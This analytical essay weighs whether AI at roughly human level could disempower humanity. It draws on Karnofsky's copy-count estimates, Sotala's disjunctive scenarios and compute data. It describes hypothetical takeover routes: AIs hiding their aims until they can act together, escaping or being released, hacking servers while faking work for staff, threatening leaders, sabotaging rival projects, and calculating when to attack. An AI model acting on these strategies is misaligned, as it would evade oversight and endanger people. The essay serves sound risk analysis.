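# Whether misaligned AI at human level could disempower humanity, and by which routes

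## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Most arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity's control over its future concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. In the usual version, such a system acquires goals that leave no room for human welfare, people cannot outthink it, and humanity dies out or loses all influence over what happens next. This argument is still common. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, counts 14 chains by 12 speakers in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, and 6 by 4 speakers in which the gap in intelligence makes AI uncontrollable.

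A less familiar argument does without superintelligence. It holds that AI systems of roughly human ability might overpower humanity, because they could be very numerous, fast and able to cooperate, and because they would have more than one way to go about it. The claim has three parts:

1. AI need not be superintelligent to overpower humanity.
2. Several routes are open to it, such as breaking into computer systems, recruiting people or seizing weapons.
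3. Closing one route does not close the others.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for the first part in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but argues that AIs with human-like skills would be enough if they outnumbered people and had more resources. He estimates that the first developer could run several hundred million of them. The second part draws heavily on Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018). Sotala objected that discussion had focused on a single scenario and proposed looking for paths of the form "A or B or C", any one of which could end badly. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give a cautious version of the third part in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They write that blocking an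 essential step lowers the risk from that pathway, but that conclusions about the overall risk also require examining the alternatives and the weaknesses that several pathways share.

Someone could accept part of this and reject the rest. For example, they might think human-level AI could win only by hacking, in which case good computer security would be enough to stop it. Or they might think there are many routes, all too weak to succeed. Karnofsky uses "could" to mean that an attack would have a real chance of success against the combined forces of the entire world, not just that success is logically possible.

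### The terms

Human-level AI, in Karnofsky's sense, is AI that has no body but can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can do. It may be better than that person at some tasks and worse at others, which matters a good deal for today's systems.

A copy is one running instance of an AI model. The model is a large file of numbers produced by training, and a company can load it onto many machines to run many copies at once. An agent is a copy that has tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and acts over many steps towards a goal. A million copies that each answer one question and stop are very different from a million agents with access to other people's computers.

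Misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. It need not be malicious or conscious. The term excludes AI that faithfully carries out the orders of a would-be dictator. Such AI may be just as dangerous, but using it this way is human misuse.

Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future, with or without mass death. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish it from extinction and from irreversible collapse, and point out that people might survive and even prosper materially with no realistic way to regain influence over civilization's direction. Because the loss must last, even a terrible disaster does not count if people recover from it, and neither does handing decisions to machines while people can still take them back. Karnofsky uses a narrower term, "defeat", for an outcome in which AI kills, enslaves or forcibly contains everyone.

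### Bostrom's list, and the same list at human level

The standard inventory of what an AI would need in order to take over comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Chapter 6 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes six "cognitive superpowers", which Katja Grace condensed to a line each in *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book. In substance they are:

- Intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent, and so acquiring whatever other abilities it lacks.
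- Strategizing: planning towards distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation: winning human support, or persuading people to release it from confinement.
- Hacking: exploiting flaws in computer systems to steal money and hardware or to escape control.
- Technology research: creating weapons, surveillance systems and means of space travel.
- Economic productivity: making money to spend on the takeover.

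Bostrom treats each of these six abilities as superhuman, partly because his book is about superintelligence, but more fundamentally because power over other agents is relative. Skill at hacking, for example, is useful only to the extent that it defeats the people defending the system. He therefore measures strategizing, social manipulation and hacking against the rivals, targets and security experts the AI would face. For the other three, the AI's ability must substantially exceed the combined ability of the rest of civilization (Grace's summary applies this stricter test to all six). Only one agent at a time can pass this test, and that agent would, almost by definition, have little to fear from competitors.

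At human level, an AI with the abilities on the list could hack as well as a competent team of intruders and manipulate people as well as recruiters, lobbyists and confidence tricksters do. These abilities would no longer guarantee victory, because humans have the same skills and also start out with the money, the armies and the machines on which the AI runs. The result depends on numbers, resources and coordination, and on how quickly people notice and respond.

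An argument about human-level skills is easier to check than one about superpowers, because nobody has ever observed a superpower, while there are long records of what people have achieved by stealing, persuading, trading and inventing. Those records are a problem for the claim. Many people have all six skills and organize themselves into gangs, companies and states, yet no group of them has yet subdued everyone else. Anyone who thinks human-level AI could do so has to explain what it would have that these groups lacked.

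Bostrom thinks it conceivable that a large enough number of human-like minds would together have the economic productivity superpower but not the strategizing one. So a population of copies might be superhuman as a group even if no single copy is, and much of the case for human-level takeover rests on this possibility. He also says that one part of an illustrative takeover plan, finding a gullible internet user and persuading them to follow simple instructions, requires only human skill.

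The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that Grace's summary quotes, criticized the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom likens the relation between a supercomputer and a person to that between a person and a mouse; Davis asks what follows if it is more like that between an elephant and a mouse. This objection, as it stands, does not apply to the human-level argument, which derives the AIs' power from their numbers rather than from greater intelligence. A similar doubt applies to numbers, though, since ants outnumber people but are not more powerful.

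Intelligence amplification is the item that least fits human-level AI. AI that does AI research as well as human researchers might not stay at human level for long. Even if it did, Karnofsky notes, it could find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. But the claim concerns what AI could do before reaching superintelligence, or without ever reaching it.

### What software adds to equal ability

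An AI that did every task exactly as well as a person would still have up to four advantages: its operator can copy it, it may work faster, it does not need rest, and its copies may share knowledge and aims. All four appear regularly in arguments about takeover, usually together, although some are facts about software and others are guesses about how future systems will behave.

Each copy of an AI model has all the original's skills from the moment it starts, whereas a second surgeon takes many years to train. Each running copy needs computing hardware, so the number of copies depends on how much hardware their operators own, rent or steal. The claim that output grows in proportion to the number of copies is an assumption. *Superintelligence 5*, Grace's post on an earlier chapter of Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed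 would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. A commenter on the post claimed that important discoveries per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. A forum comment citing an unpublished count is weak evidence, but if the decline is real, a large population of copies would produce less than its size suggests, even if the replies are right about the cause.

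AI's speed advantage is partly observed and partly assumed. Current language models read and write faster than people do. Grace's post also reports Bostrom's figures for hardware, with components ten million times faster than neurons, but a component's speed is weak evidence of how quickly a system can finish a piece of thinking. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, assumes a speed 10 to 100 times that of humans as part of his definition of "powerful AI". He sets that definition well above human level (smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields), and adds that the physical world or other software may slow such a system down. Faster thinking does not make a cell culture grow faster, for example, so the advantage should be largest for jobs done entirely on computers and smallest for jobs that need factories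 or laboratories.

AI can also work without rest, in the narrow sense that software does not sleep or take holidays. But an agent may not stay competent through weeks of unbroken work, because errors can accumulate even without fatigue.

The advantage of shared knowledge and aims needs the most care. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, but what a copy learns during a task normally stays with it unless it passes the information on or someone trains it into the model. Grace accordingly limits the sharing of memories to "at least" some forms of AI. On aims, she says only that copies *could* have well-aligned goals as a result of duplication. There are two reasons to doubt that they would. First, Amodei notes that AI models show different personalities or behaviours under different circumstances, so a copy working in a bank may behave differently from one working in a hospital.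 Second, copies with the same disposition can still have opposing goals. If a model is devoted to whichever client it serves, two copies will work against each other when their clients meet in court. Amodei's definition includes copies that can all work together "in the same way humans would collaborate", which is a reasonable assumption for a thought experiment, but copying alone does not produce that cooperation.

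### Human level in 2026

In 2026, the same AI model can outdo experts at one task and fail at another that a competent freelancer would finish. This unevenness does not fit the idea of a line that systems cross, which the definition of human-level AI suggests.

The Remote Labor Index, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI, comes close to testing Karnofsky's definition directly. It measures how well AI agents complete real commissions from the freelance market. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the main score is the share of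 projects on which the evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

That share rose from 2.5% for the best system at the index's launch in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored the 16.1%, and two other recent models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, reached 8.3% and 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* adds that the evaluators could assess only 218 of the 240 projects for Fable 5. If the 16.1% is a share of those 218, about 35 projects passed, and the rate would still be close to 15% even if the other 22 had all failed.

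The best of these systems fails on about five projects in six, which on its face puts it well short of human level. But the index compares it with a different specialist for each kind of project, and no single person could match all of them either. An architect, for example, would do badly at the animation. The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* points out that the index also leaves out work that needs live contact with people, such as customer service and project management. So the score gives little indication of how well these systems persuade or organize people, which some of the routes would require.

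Other evidence points the opposite way. Early in 2026 Amodei reported that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to them. He runs a company that sells such models, and his report about engineers is anecdotal, but a system that makes even partial progress on an open problem in mathematics is doing something most skilled people cannot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds, however, that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving cars the notable exception.

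It makes more sense, then, to ask whether AI has the skills a given route needs. A system that draws bad floor plans may still be excellent at breaking into computer systems. Sotala builds on this point with the idea of a crucial capability, a single ability that is dangerous at a sufficient level even in an AI that is not superintelligent. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that control can become inadequate without AI surpassing people in every domain, if more limited systems run at sufficient scale or influence important decisions.

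Uneven abilities can also work against the AI. If a plan has ten necessary steps and the AI can't carry out one of them, the plan fails unless the AI can get the missing skill elsewhere. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about nine months, so any assessment of the level of current systems goes out of date quickly.

### Could it, and would it

The three-part claim concerns only whether AI could overpower humanity if it tried, not whether it would try. Karnofsky separates the two questions by supposing that "for some weird reason" people build AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asking what would happen then. He thinks that if the systems could succeed, people should already worry, even before anyone has analysed how an AI might come to have goals of its own. If they could not, that would be reassuring about AI of this kind, whatever its goals.

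Amodei also separates whether AI could take over from whether it would choose to, and he treats the second as the key question. He imagines powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a datacenter, and thinks it clear that this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He can cover ability in a few sentences because he assumes so much of it, but whether AI at human level would be able to take over is disputed.

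What copies of a model want cannot be fully separated from what they can do. If they do not share an aim, they will not work together to overthrow anything, however competent each one is. Karnofsky's premise assumes from the outset that they coordinate, which is one of the hardest parts of a takeover.

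## Kaj Sotala's 2018 map of separate paths

Kaj Sotala wanted to replace a story that runs roughly like this: a research group builds a general AI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators, and takes over the world. The story ends in disaster only if every step happens, so critics had argued that anyone who rejected a single step could set the worry aside. Sotala agreed that the story was full of burdensome details, but he didn't think the risk depended on it.

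Sotala first replied in three blog posts in 2016. He had outlined possible paths to superintelligence in a 2010 paper, *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*. The first post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, added a path without a sudden leap, in which people hand over more and more of society's work to machines.

The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines terms that describe the dispute between Sotala and his critics. In a conjunctive model, a disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, so it can be no more probable than the least likely condition. Any one condition is enough in a disjunctive model, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most likely condition.

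Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2018 book chapter that also appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), gives the full version of the argument. It starts from a fault tree that Barrett and Baum published in 2017. Engineers use these diagrams to work out which failures lead to an accident. In this tree, a catastrophe requires both that a superintelligent AI gains the power to dominate the world and that its actions are unsafe. Sotala keeps this division between what an AI can do and what it values, but he mostly leaves values aside and looks for more ways an AI could become able to do great harm.

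### Crucial capabilities

Sotala argues that people worry about superintelligence because it is assumed to have whatever abilities a takeover requires, and that an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous. He does not claim to know all of these crucial capabilities, and focuses on three that could do major damage.

Social manipulation means persuading enough people to do what the AI wants, and a single head of state may be enough. Sotala cites research in which a computer model used people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities more accurately than their friends could. He also mentions press reports, which he notes are disputed, that the marketing firm Cambridge Analytica influenced the American election and the British referendum on EU membership in 2016. This is weak evidence, since a model that can predict someone's personality may not be able to change their vote.

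Sotala had better examples for cyberwarfare, meaning attacks on the computer systems behind critical infrastructure. In 2017, the WannaCry malware infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted hospitals. Another attack, reported in 2016, disconnected three substations in Ukraine and cut off power to about half the homes in a region of some 1.3 million people. But Sotala acknowledges that no cyberattack had yet directly caused a death, so these cases fall far short of a global catastrophe.

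Biological warfare is the clearest case of humans acquiring the means to kill on a vast scale. The Soviet Union could produce about 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year. But it relied on a state programme to do this, so the example is weak evidence of what a group without factories or laboratory staff could achieve.

Sotala argues that catastrophic harm does not require superhuman skill. Whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war, and he thinks the values of the people in key positions have prevented such disasters. This is a good argument against the idea that only a superintelligence could be dangerous, but it does not show that human-level intelligence is enough, because a president's ability to launch missiles comes from the office rather than from intelligence. The danger from a human-level AI therefore depends a lot on what it can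 get access to.

One capability may help an AI gain another. An AI that is good at manipulation could recruit people with the skills it lacks, and one that is good at hacking could steal compromising information and use it for blackmail. An AI could make up for some of its weaknesses this way, though it would have to find suitable helpers and keep them loyal.

How good an AI must be at any of these things to be dangerous depends on the world's defences. Sotala gives the example of biological warfare, where the dangerous level of offensive skill depends on how well the world can defend itself against disease. The same system could be a major risk in a world that takes a year to make a vaccine and a much smaller one in a world that takes a month.

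It also means that people can lower the risk without changing the AI. A reader of Sotala's summary on the forum LessWrong concluded that work to reduce civilization's vulnerabilities in general might also reduce the risk from AI. When another reader asked what could protect against an AI that was dangerous but unable to dominate the world, Sotala replied that he assumed such measures existed but found it hard to say what they were, because he thought too much depended on how society and the technology developed.

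### Decisive and major strategic advantage

In the classic story, an AI needs what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". Sotala considers this requirement unnecessarily strong, because an AI that destroyed humanity and was itself destroyed in the process would cause a catastrophe without dominating the world.

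He therefore introduces the concept of a major strategic advantage, which is large enough "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He defines a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being across the world and kill ten million people or more. The lower bar matters because some defences might prevent world domination without preventing deaths on this scale. Also, if domination turned out to be extremely unlikely, people who had heard only about it might wrongly conclude they had nothing to worry about.

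Sotala thinks an AI is much more likely to gain a major advantage than a decisive one. The definitions make a major advantage at least as likely, since an AI that could dominate the world could presumably also kill ten million people. His claim that it is much more likely is a judgement, and he gives no number.

A major advantage is not enough for disempowerment. The First World War killed more than ten million people, but humanity still controlled its own future afterward. Sotala connects the two through what he calls global turbulence, in which a disaster has weakened institutions and made it harder to cooperate or plan ahead. Another uncontrolled AI might then succeed where the first had failed. But a disaster could also make this less likely by frightening governments into controlling AI much more strictly.

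### Five choices

Sotala summarizes the chapter in a table that works like a set of choices. Picking one option under each heading gives the outline of a scenario:

- Degree of advantage: decisive or major.
- Threshold for acting: how capable the AI must be before it turns against people, which can be anything from very low to very high.
- Source of capability: a takeoff by one AI, a collective takeoff, crucial capabilities, or a gradual shift of power.
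- Way of gaining autonomy: escape, voluntary release, or remaining confined while effectively in control.
- Number of AIs: one or many.

A takeoff is a process in which AI becomes far more capable than humanity. Sotala distinguishes three versions for a single AI. In an intelligence explosion, AI designs more intelligent AI, which designs still more intelligent AI. In a speed explosion, AI designs faster hardware, runs on it, and so designs the next generation sooner. In a hardware overhang, computers are already powerful enough to run AI in huge numbers before the right software exists, so thousands or millions of copies can start running once someone writes it.

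The hardware overhang is the version closest to the human-level argument. Sotala says the copies of the AI might or might not be superintelligent, but their number alone would allow coordinated operations on a massive scale. He adds that an overhang can appear even if the first AI needs a lot of hardware, because better software may soon reduce the requirement. His example is a program that used specialized chips to learn to play Atari games. Within about a year, another method got better results on a standard processor with less training time.

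In a collective takeoff, no single AI has to become dominant. Sotala takes from J. Storrs Hall the argument that fast AIs would do better to trade among themselves, because they can exchange ideas with each other much more quickly than with people. Hall imagined an AI economy that grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade, more than tripling every year. Those figures are an illustration of what might happen, not a measured trend.

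In distinguishing one AI from many, the chapter counts any number of copies with the same goals as one AI, so a million such copies cooperating would go under "one". In his third post, *AI risk model* (2016), Sotala had treated cooperating AIs as a separate case and noted that they need not be individually superintelligent if they could coordinate at a superhuman level. He thought this most likely if they all had the same creator.

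Sotala doubts that people would be safer if AIs had different goals and could be played off against each other. He thinks people might be harmed when the AIs fight each other. He grants that AIs with human values could help defend against the rest, but each additional AI might also escape human control, and the defenders have to succeed every time.

### Why people might release an AI

In the classic story the developers try to keep their AI confined, and much of the early debate was about whether they could. Sotala's second post (2016), also called *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, points out that this matters little if somebody else sets an AI free on purpose. By 2018 he had five reasons why someone might:

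- Profit or competitive pressure. A company that lets AI run its business may beat one that waits for human decisions. Established firms have more to lose from a malfunction, but this gives start-ups an opening. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million, and the industry still trusted algorithms with enormous sums.
- Crime or terrorism, which he added after the posts. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued that if someone tells an AI to make money and it independently decides to break the law, prosecutors may be unable to convict that person of the crime. Terrorists who left an attack to an AI-run company would also risk only the company's resources, and not their own lives.
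- Ethical or philosophical conviction. Some people may think it wrong to confine an AI, and a designer might come to see it as something like a child.
- Confidence. The developers may believe that the AI is too weak to be dangerous, or that it shares human values.
- Desperation. Someone who is dying, or losing a war, might prefer a small chance that the AI will save them to near-certain death.

The commercial reason has the most evidence behind it. The case for desperation rests on what a rational person would do in an extreme situation, and Sotala gives no example of it. *AI as Strategist*, from the research organization RAND, describes a recent case of ordinary release, in which designers had "turned loose" AI agents to carry out various tasks and the agents met online to exchange messages. The designers needed no motive beyond wanting work done. Agents released this way are not yet independent,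 because an agent that runs on its developer's servers stops when the developer switches it off.

An AI could also control decisions while confined, if people carry out its recommendations. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. He compares this to bureaucrats following procedures to the letter to avoid blame.

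### Why an AI might act early

It may seem obvious that an AI planning a takeover would wait until it was sure to win. Sotala argues that it might not, and begins with a simple rule from Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. Let P be the AI's estimate of its chance of success, and let U be how much it values each outcome. A rational AI attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

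As long as the AI prefers success to failure, this is the same as saying that P must exceed

(U(cooperation) − U(failure)) / (U(success) − U(failure)).

So an AI that gains little from cooperating, or has little to lose by failing, will attack on worse odds of success.

A rival changes the calculation, because waiting also gives the rival time to prepare. In an example with invented numbers, an AI values success at 100, continued cooperation with people at 30, and either failure or a rival's takeover at 0. It has a 10% chance of success if it attacks now and a 40% chance if it prepares for another year. In one case there is no rival. In the other, there is an 80% chance that a rival takes over during the year, so waiting can help only in the remaining 20% of cases.

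| What the AI does | Value with no rival | Value with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks now | 10 | 10 |
| Prepares for a year, then attacks | 40 | 8 |
| Keeps cooperating | 30 | 6 |

The AI does best to prepare if it has no rival, but if it has one, it does best to attack at once, even though it expects to fail nine times out of ten. If the chance of a takeover by the rival were below 75%, preparing would again be better.

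Sotala adds that the AI might have a smaller goal than taking over the world, such as securing enough autonomy to resist a more powerful AI later, or using threats to extract resources. It would be more willing to act if it could hide, had allies to protect it from retaliation, or expected people to destroy it anyway.

Shulman reaches a more reassuring conclusion. He argues that when an AI could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity, its poor odds also weaken its motive for conflict, so its choice depends heavily on what it expects from cooperating. In the invented example, if people doubled the value of cooperation from 30 to 60, cooperating would be worth 12 even with the rival present, and the AI would no longer gain by attacking.

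A human-level AI has a further reason not to attack, because it depends on electricity, computer chips and the people who supply them. An attack that wrecked the economy would endanger the AI too. Sotala therefore expects an AI to be more willing to attack if it can choose its targets precisely, if it can rebuild what it destroys, or if machines already do most of the work. A pandemic would be a poor weapon while the AI still needs human workers. This dependence would not restrain an AI that misjudged its situation, and Sotala lists irrationality as a factor that can make an attack either more or less likely.

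If AIs do act early, most of their attempts should fail, which would give people warnings that are absent from the classic story. But the failed attempts might still do great harm, which is why Sotala pairs the argument with his lower bar of a major advantage.

### The four sample scenarios

Sotala gives four scenarios to show how different choices produce different stories. The last column, added here, marks whether each scenario needs a superintelligence.

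| Scenario | Advantage | Threshold for acting | Source of capability | Autonomy | AIs | Needs superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | High | Intelligence explosion | Escape | One | Yes |
| The gradual takeover | Major | High | Gradual shift of power | Release for economic reasons | Many | No |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Low | Crucial capabilities | Escape | Many | No |
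| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | High | Crucial capabilities | Confined but in control | One | No, but probably superhuman strategy |

The classic takeover is the story Sotala set out to replace, except that the AI also gathers resources in secret before it attacks.

In the gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals hand over functions to AI because it is profitable and works well. Eventually AI systems make all the decisions, and society depends on them too heavily to change course. Some of the systems become generally intelligent along the way, but none has to outthink humanity. The label "major" fits this case poorly, because AI systems that make all the decisions seem to have something closer to a decisive advantage, which they may have gained without killing anyone.

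The "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario follows from the argument for acting early. In it, many developers build AIs that are misaligned but not yet enormously capable. The AIs each suspect that another will overtake them, so they attack despite poor odds and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

In the scenario "Is humanity feeling lucky?", Google follows the advice of a strategy AI and becomes steadily more powerful. The AI writes hard-to-understand code that quietly sabotages competing AI projects, until Google dominates the world. The AI needs only a few crucial capabilities. But its strategic advice would have to be better than anything Google's competitors and the world's governments could produce, which looks more like one of Bostrom's superpowers than human-level skill.

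Three of the four scenarios do not require full superintelligence, but they support the idea of a takeover by human-level AI less than that count suggests. None of the four describes AI of roughly human ability seizing power by force and keeping it. People eventually contain the desperate AIs, so that scenario is a catastrophe without lasting disempowerment. The gradual takeover does end in a loss of control, but only because people give control away.

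### Possibilities without probabilities

Sotala's table contains no probabilities. Counting every sub-option except the threshold for acting and the entry "something else" gives 288 combinations (two degrees of advantage, eight sources of capability, nine ways of gaining autonomy, and one AI or many). This number doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is, since splitting each source of capability in two would double it, and some of the combinations may make no sense.

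A later survey of a related subject, *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse*, rates each scenario's severity and its likelihood if a stated background scenario holds. It also describes its example stories as speculative. The ratings are guesses, but readers can dispute them and use them to decide which scenario to deal with first. Sotala's table doesn't help with that decision, and he says that each path still has to be assessed separately for its plausibility and for the best way to prevent it.

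In the LessWrong thread *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a critic who admitted to having read the 2016 posts only briefly complained that Sotala had left out a lot. The complaint has some merit, because each entry in the table involves several steps. To cause a catastrophe through cyberwarfare, an AI must gain the freedom to act, find weaknesses in systems that matter, avoid discovery while it prepares, and do more damage than people can repair. The criticism that Sotala began with, that every step has to happen, therefore applies again within each path. How much the existence of several paths adds to the total risk depends on how likely each path is and whether the same obstacle could block many of them.

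## Holden Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes describes a lasting takeover by force that needs only human-level AI, and estimates how many AIs would take part. None of Sotala's four scenarios includes such a takeover. The essay assumes that the AIs coordinate, and discusses how they become so numerous, how they stop people from switching them off, and who wins when they compete with humans for resources.

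### From a training run to a population

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs a user very little to run. A developer that has just trained a model therefore has enough hardware to run a great many copies of it.

He takes his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing it would take to train and run an AI that could transform the economy. He assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives the running time that the same amount of computing could provide:

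10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

These are copy-years, so the developer could run 300 million copies for one year or 30 million for ten. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so 300 million copies would equal about 6% of it. They would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one.

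Both inputs come from wide ranges. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and using that estimate instead would cut the population to 30 million. But his training cost is also on the low side, and he says the central estimates for both would give a larger population than his.

By Karnofsky's method, the more computing it takes to train human-level AI, the more copies the developer can run on the day it is finished. If human-level AI takes less computing to train than he assumed, it will arrive sooner, but in smaller numbers.

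### The same sum with later inputs

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That is 1/2,000 of Karnofsky's figure. Grok 4 is not human-level AI in his sense, but we can use its training compute to estimate how many copies a developer could have run if a training run of that size had produced a human-level AI.

| Training (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP per second) | Copy-years | Share of 5 billion people, if all run for one year |
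|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 300 million | 6% |
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁵ (Cotra's central estimate) | 30 million | 0.6% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 160,000 | 0.003% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 2 × 10¹² (assumed) | 8 million | 0.2% |

The computing power needed to run the model, given in the last row, is an assumption, but figures for real models support it. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the Epoch AI article *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. They also put human thinking at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. A model that used 240 billion FLOP per token and worked at that pace would need about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second.

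This treats one of the model's tokens as worth one of a person's, which may be too generous. According to the same article, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. That is 3 to 33 times as many as a person would "think" in that time. Adjusting for this would reduce the 8 million to between 240,000 and 2.4 million.

If the training run took three months, the same machines could run four times as many copies at once, or 32 million instead of 8 million, for as long as the developer used them for this purpose. This assumes that the chips would run copies as efficiently as they had trained the model.

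Denain and colleagues instead base their estimate on GPT-5's actual daily output, which they calculate at about 19 trillion tokens. Dividing this by the 240,000 tokens a person thinks in an eight-hour workday gives about 80 million "digital workers". Dividing it by the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for a day's software work gives 2.4 to 24 million. Their combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it applies only to tasks that AI can already do. The article's abstract says "tens of millions" instead, which suggests that the central figure is uncertain.

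Other estimates vary just as widely. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) has intermediate estimates for 2030 ranging from 60,000 to 400 million digital minds, depending on how much of the available computing power goes to them and whether each needs as much as a small language model or a human brain. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, the computing needed to run an AI worker varies by task, so the number of workers a given set of chips can support depends on the job. A large model takes a lot of computing to train but can then do complex tasks with less than a small model needs.

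Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The estimate of 7 million digital workers assumed that OpenAI had about 480,000 of these for running models. At the same rate, all the world's AI chips could support about 290 million digital workers, again about 6% of the working-age population. Karnofsky's several hundred million is therefore plausible for all the world's AI hardware in the mid-2020s, but very high for a single developer.

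Karnofsky regards this as only a starting point. The AIs could earn money to rent more hardware, and their research could make it possible to run more copies on the same chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, support the possibility of running more copies on the same chips. They calculate that if AI did all AI research, efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply the automated research workforce a hundredfold "over months or years". That would turn 7 million into 700 million. However, the calculation assumes that AI can do all of the research, and they describe the evidence about what would follow as preliminary and mixed.

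### The populations that companies run and expect

Companies in 2026 run far fewer agents on their own work than these calculations allow. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure covers the company's main internal platform and excludes agents run by customers. Claude, the model behind the agents, was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

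If they ran around the clock, these agents would work the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using only 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (OpenAI, 2026).

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic supervises its agents. A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Software therefore does most of the monitoring even with 30,000 agents, and a population of millions would depend on it even more.

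Amodei expects such a population soon. Like Karnofsky, he infers that the hardware used to train a powerful AI could then run "millions of instances" of it, and he says this matches the clusters of chips that companies are projected to have by about 2027. His imagined "country of geniuses" has 50 million inhabitants, who can each take ten mental steps for every one of ours. Together they would take as many steps per day as 500 million ordinary people, which is close to Karnofsky's range. But Amodei chose the 50 million for a thought experiment rather than calculating it, and his geniuses are well above human level.

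Running copies faster also uses computing power that could run more copies. A copy that thinks ten times as fast needs about ten times as many operations per second, so a given set of chips can run fewer such copies. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed is only correct if that number was calculated from the computing power each copy needs at that speed.

### An "AI headquarters"

People own the servers and could turn them off, which Karnofsky agrees would make things harder for the AIs. Most servers are in a few places, so if people realized what was happening, they could shut down or attack them and eliminate most of the AIs at once.

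He therefore thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a site they control where they could safely run servers, do research and build equipment. In his main scenario, companies deploy AIs throughout the economy, including in senior decision-making and perhaps in military drones, because it is profitable. The AIs mostly behave while they wait for a chance to act together, much as would-be revolutionaries avoid hopeless attacks on their government. People occasionally catch an AI stealing or lying but keep using AI.

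The simplest way for AIs to get a headquarters is to have human allies rent or buy it. On paper it would belong to people, so the authorities would have little reason to look closely. AIs might also find security holes in a company's servers and create what Karnofsky calls "fakery", in which the staff would see AIs working hard for the company while the AIs actually used its server farm for their own plans. AIs might threaten a political leader or the head of an AI company. If they already operated enough weapons, they could defend some territory themselves or make a deal with a government.

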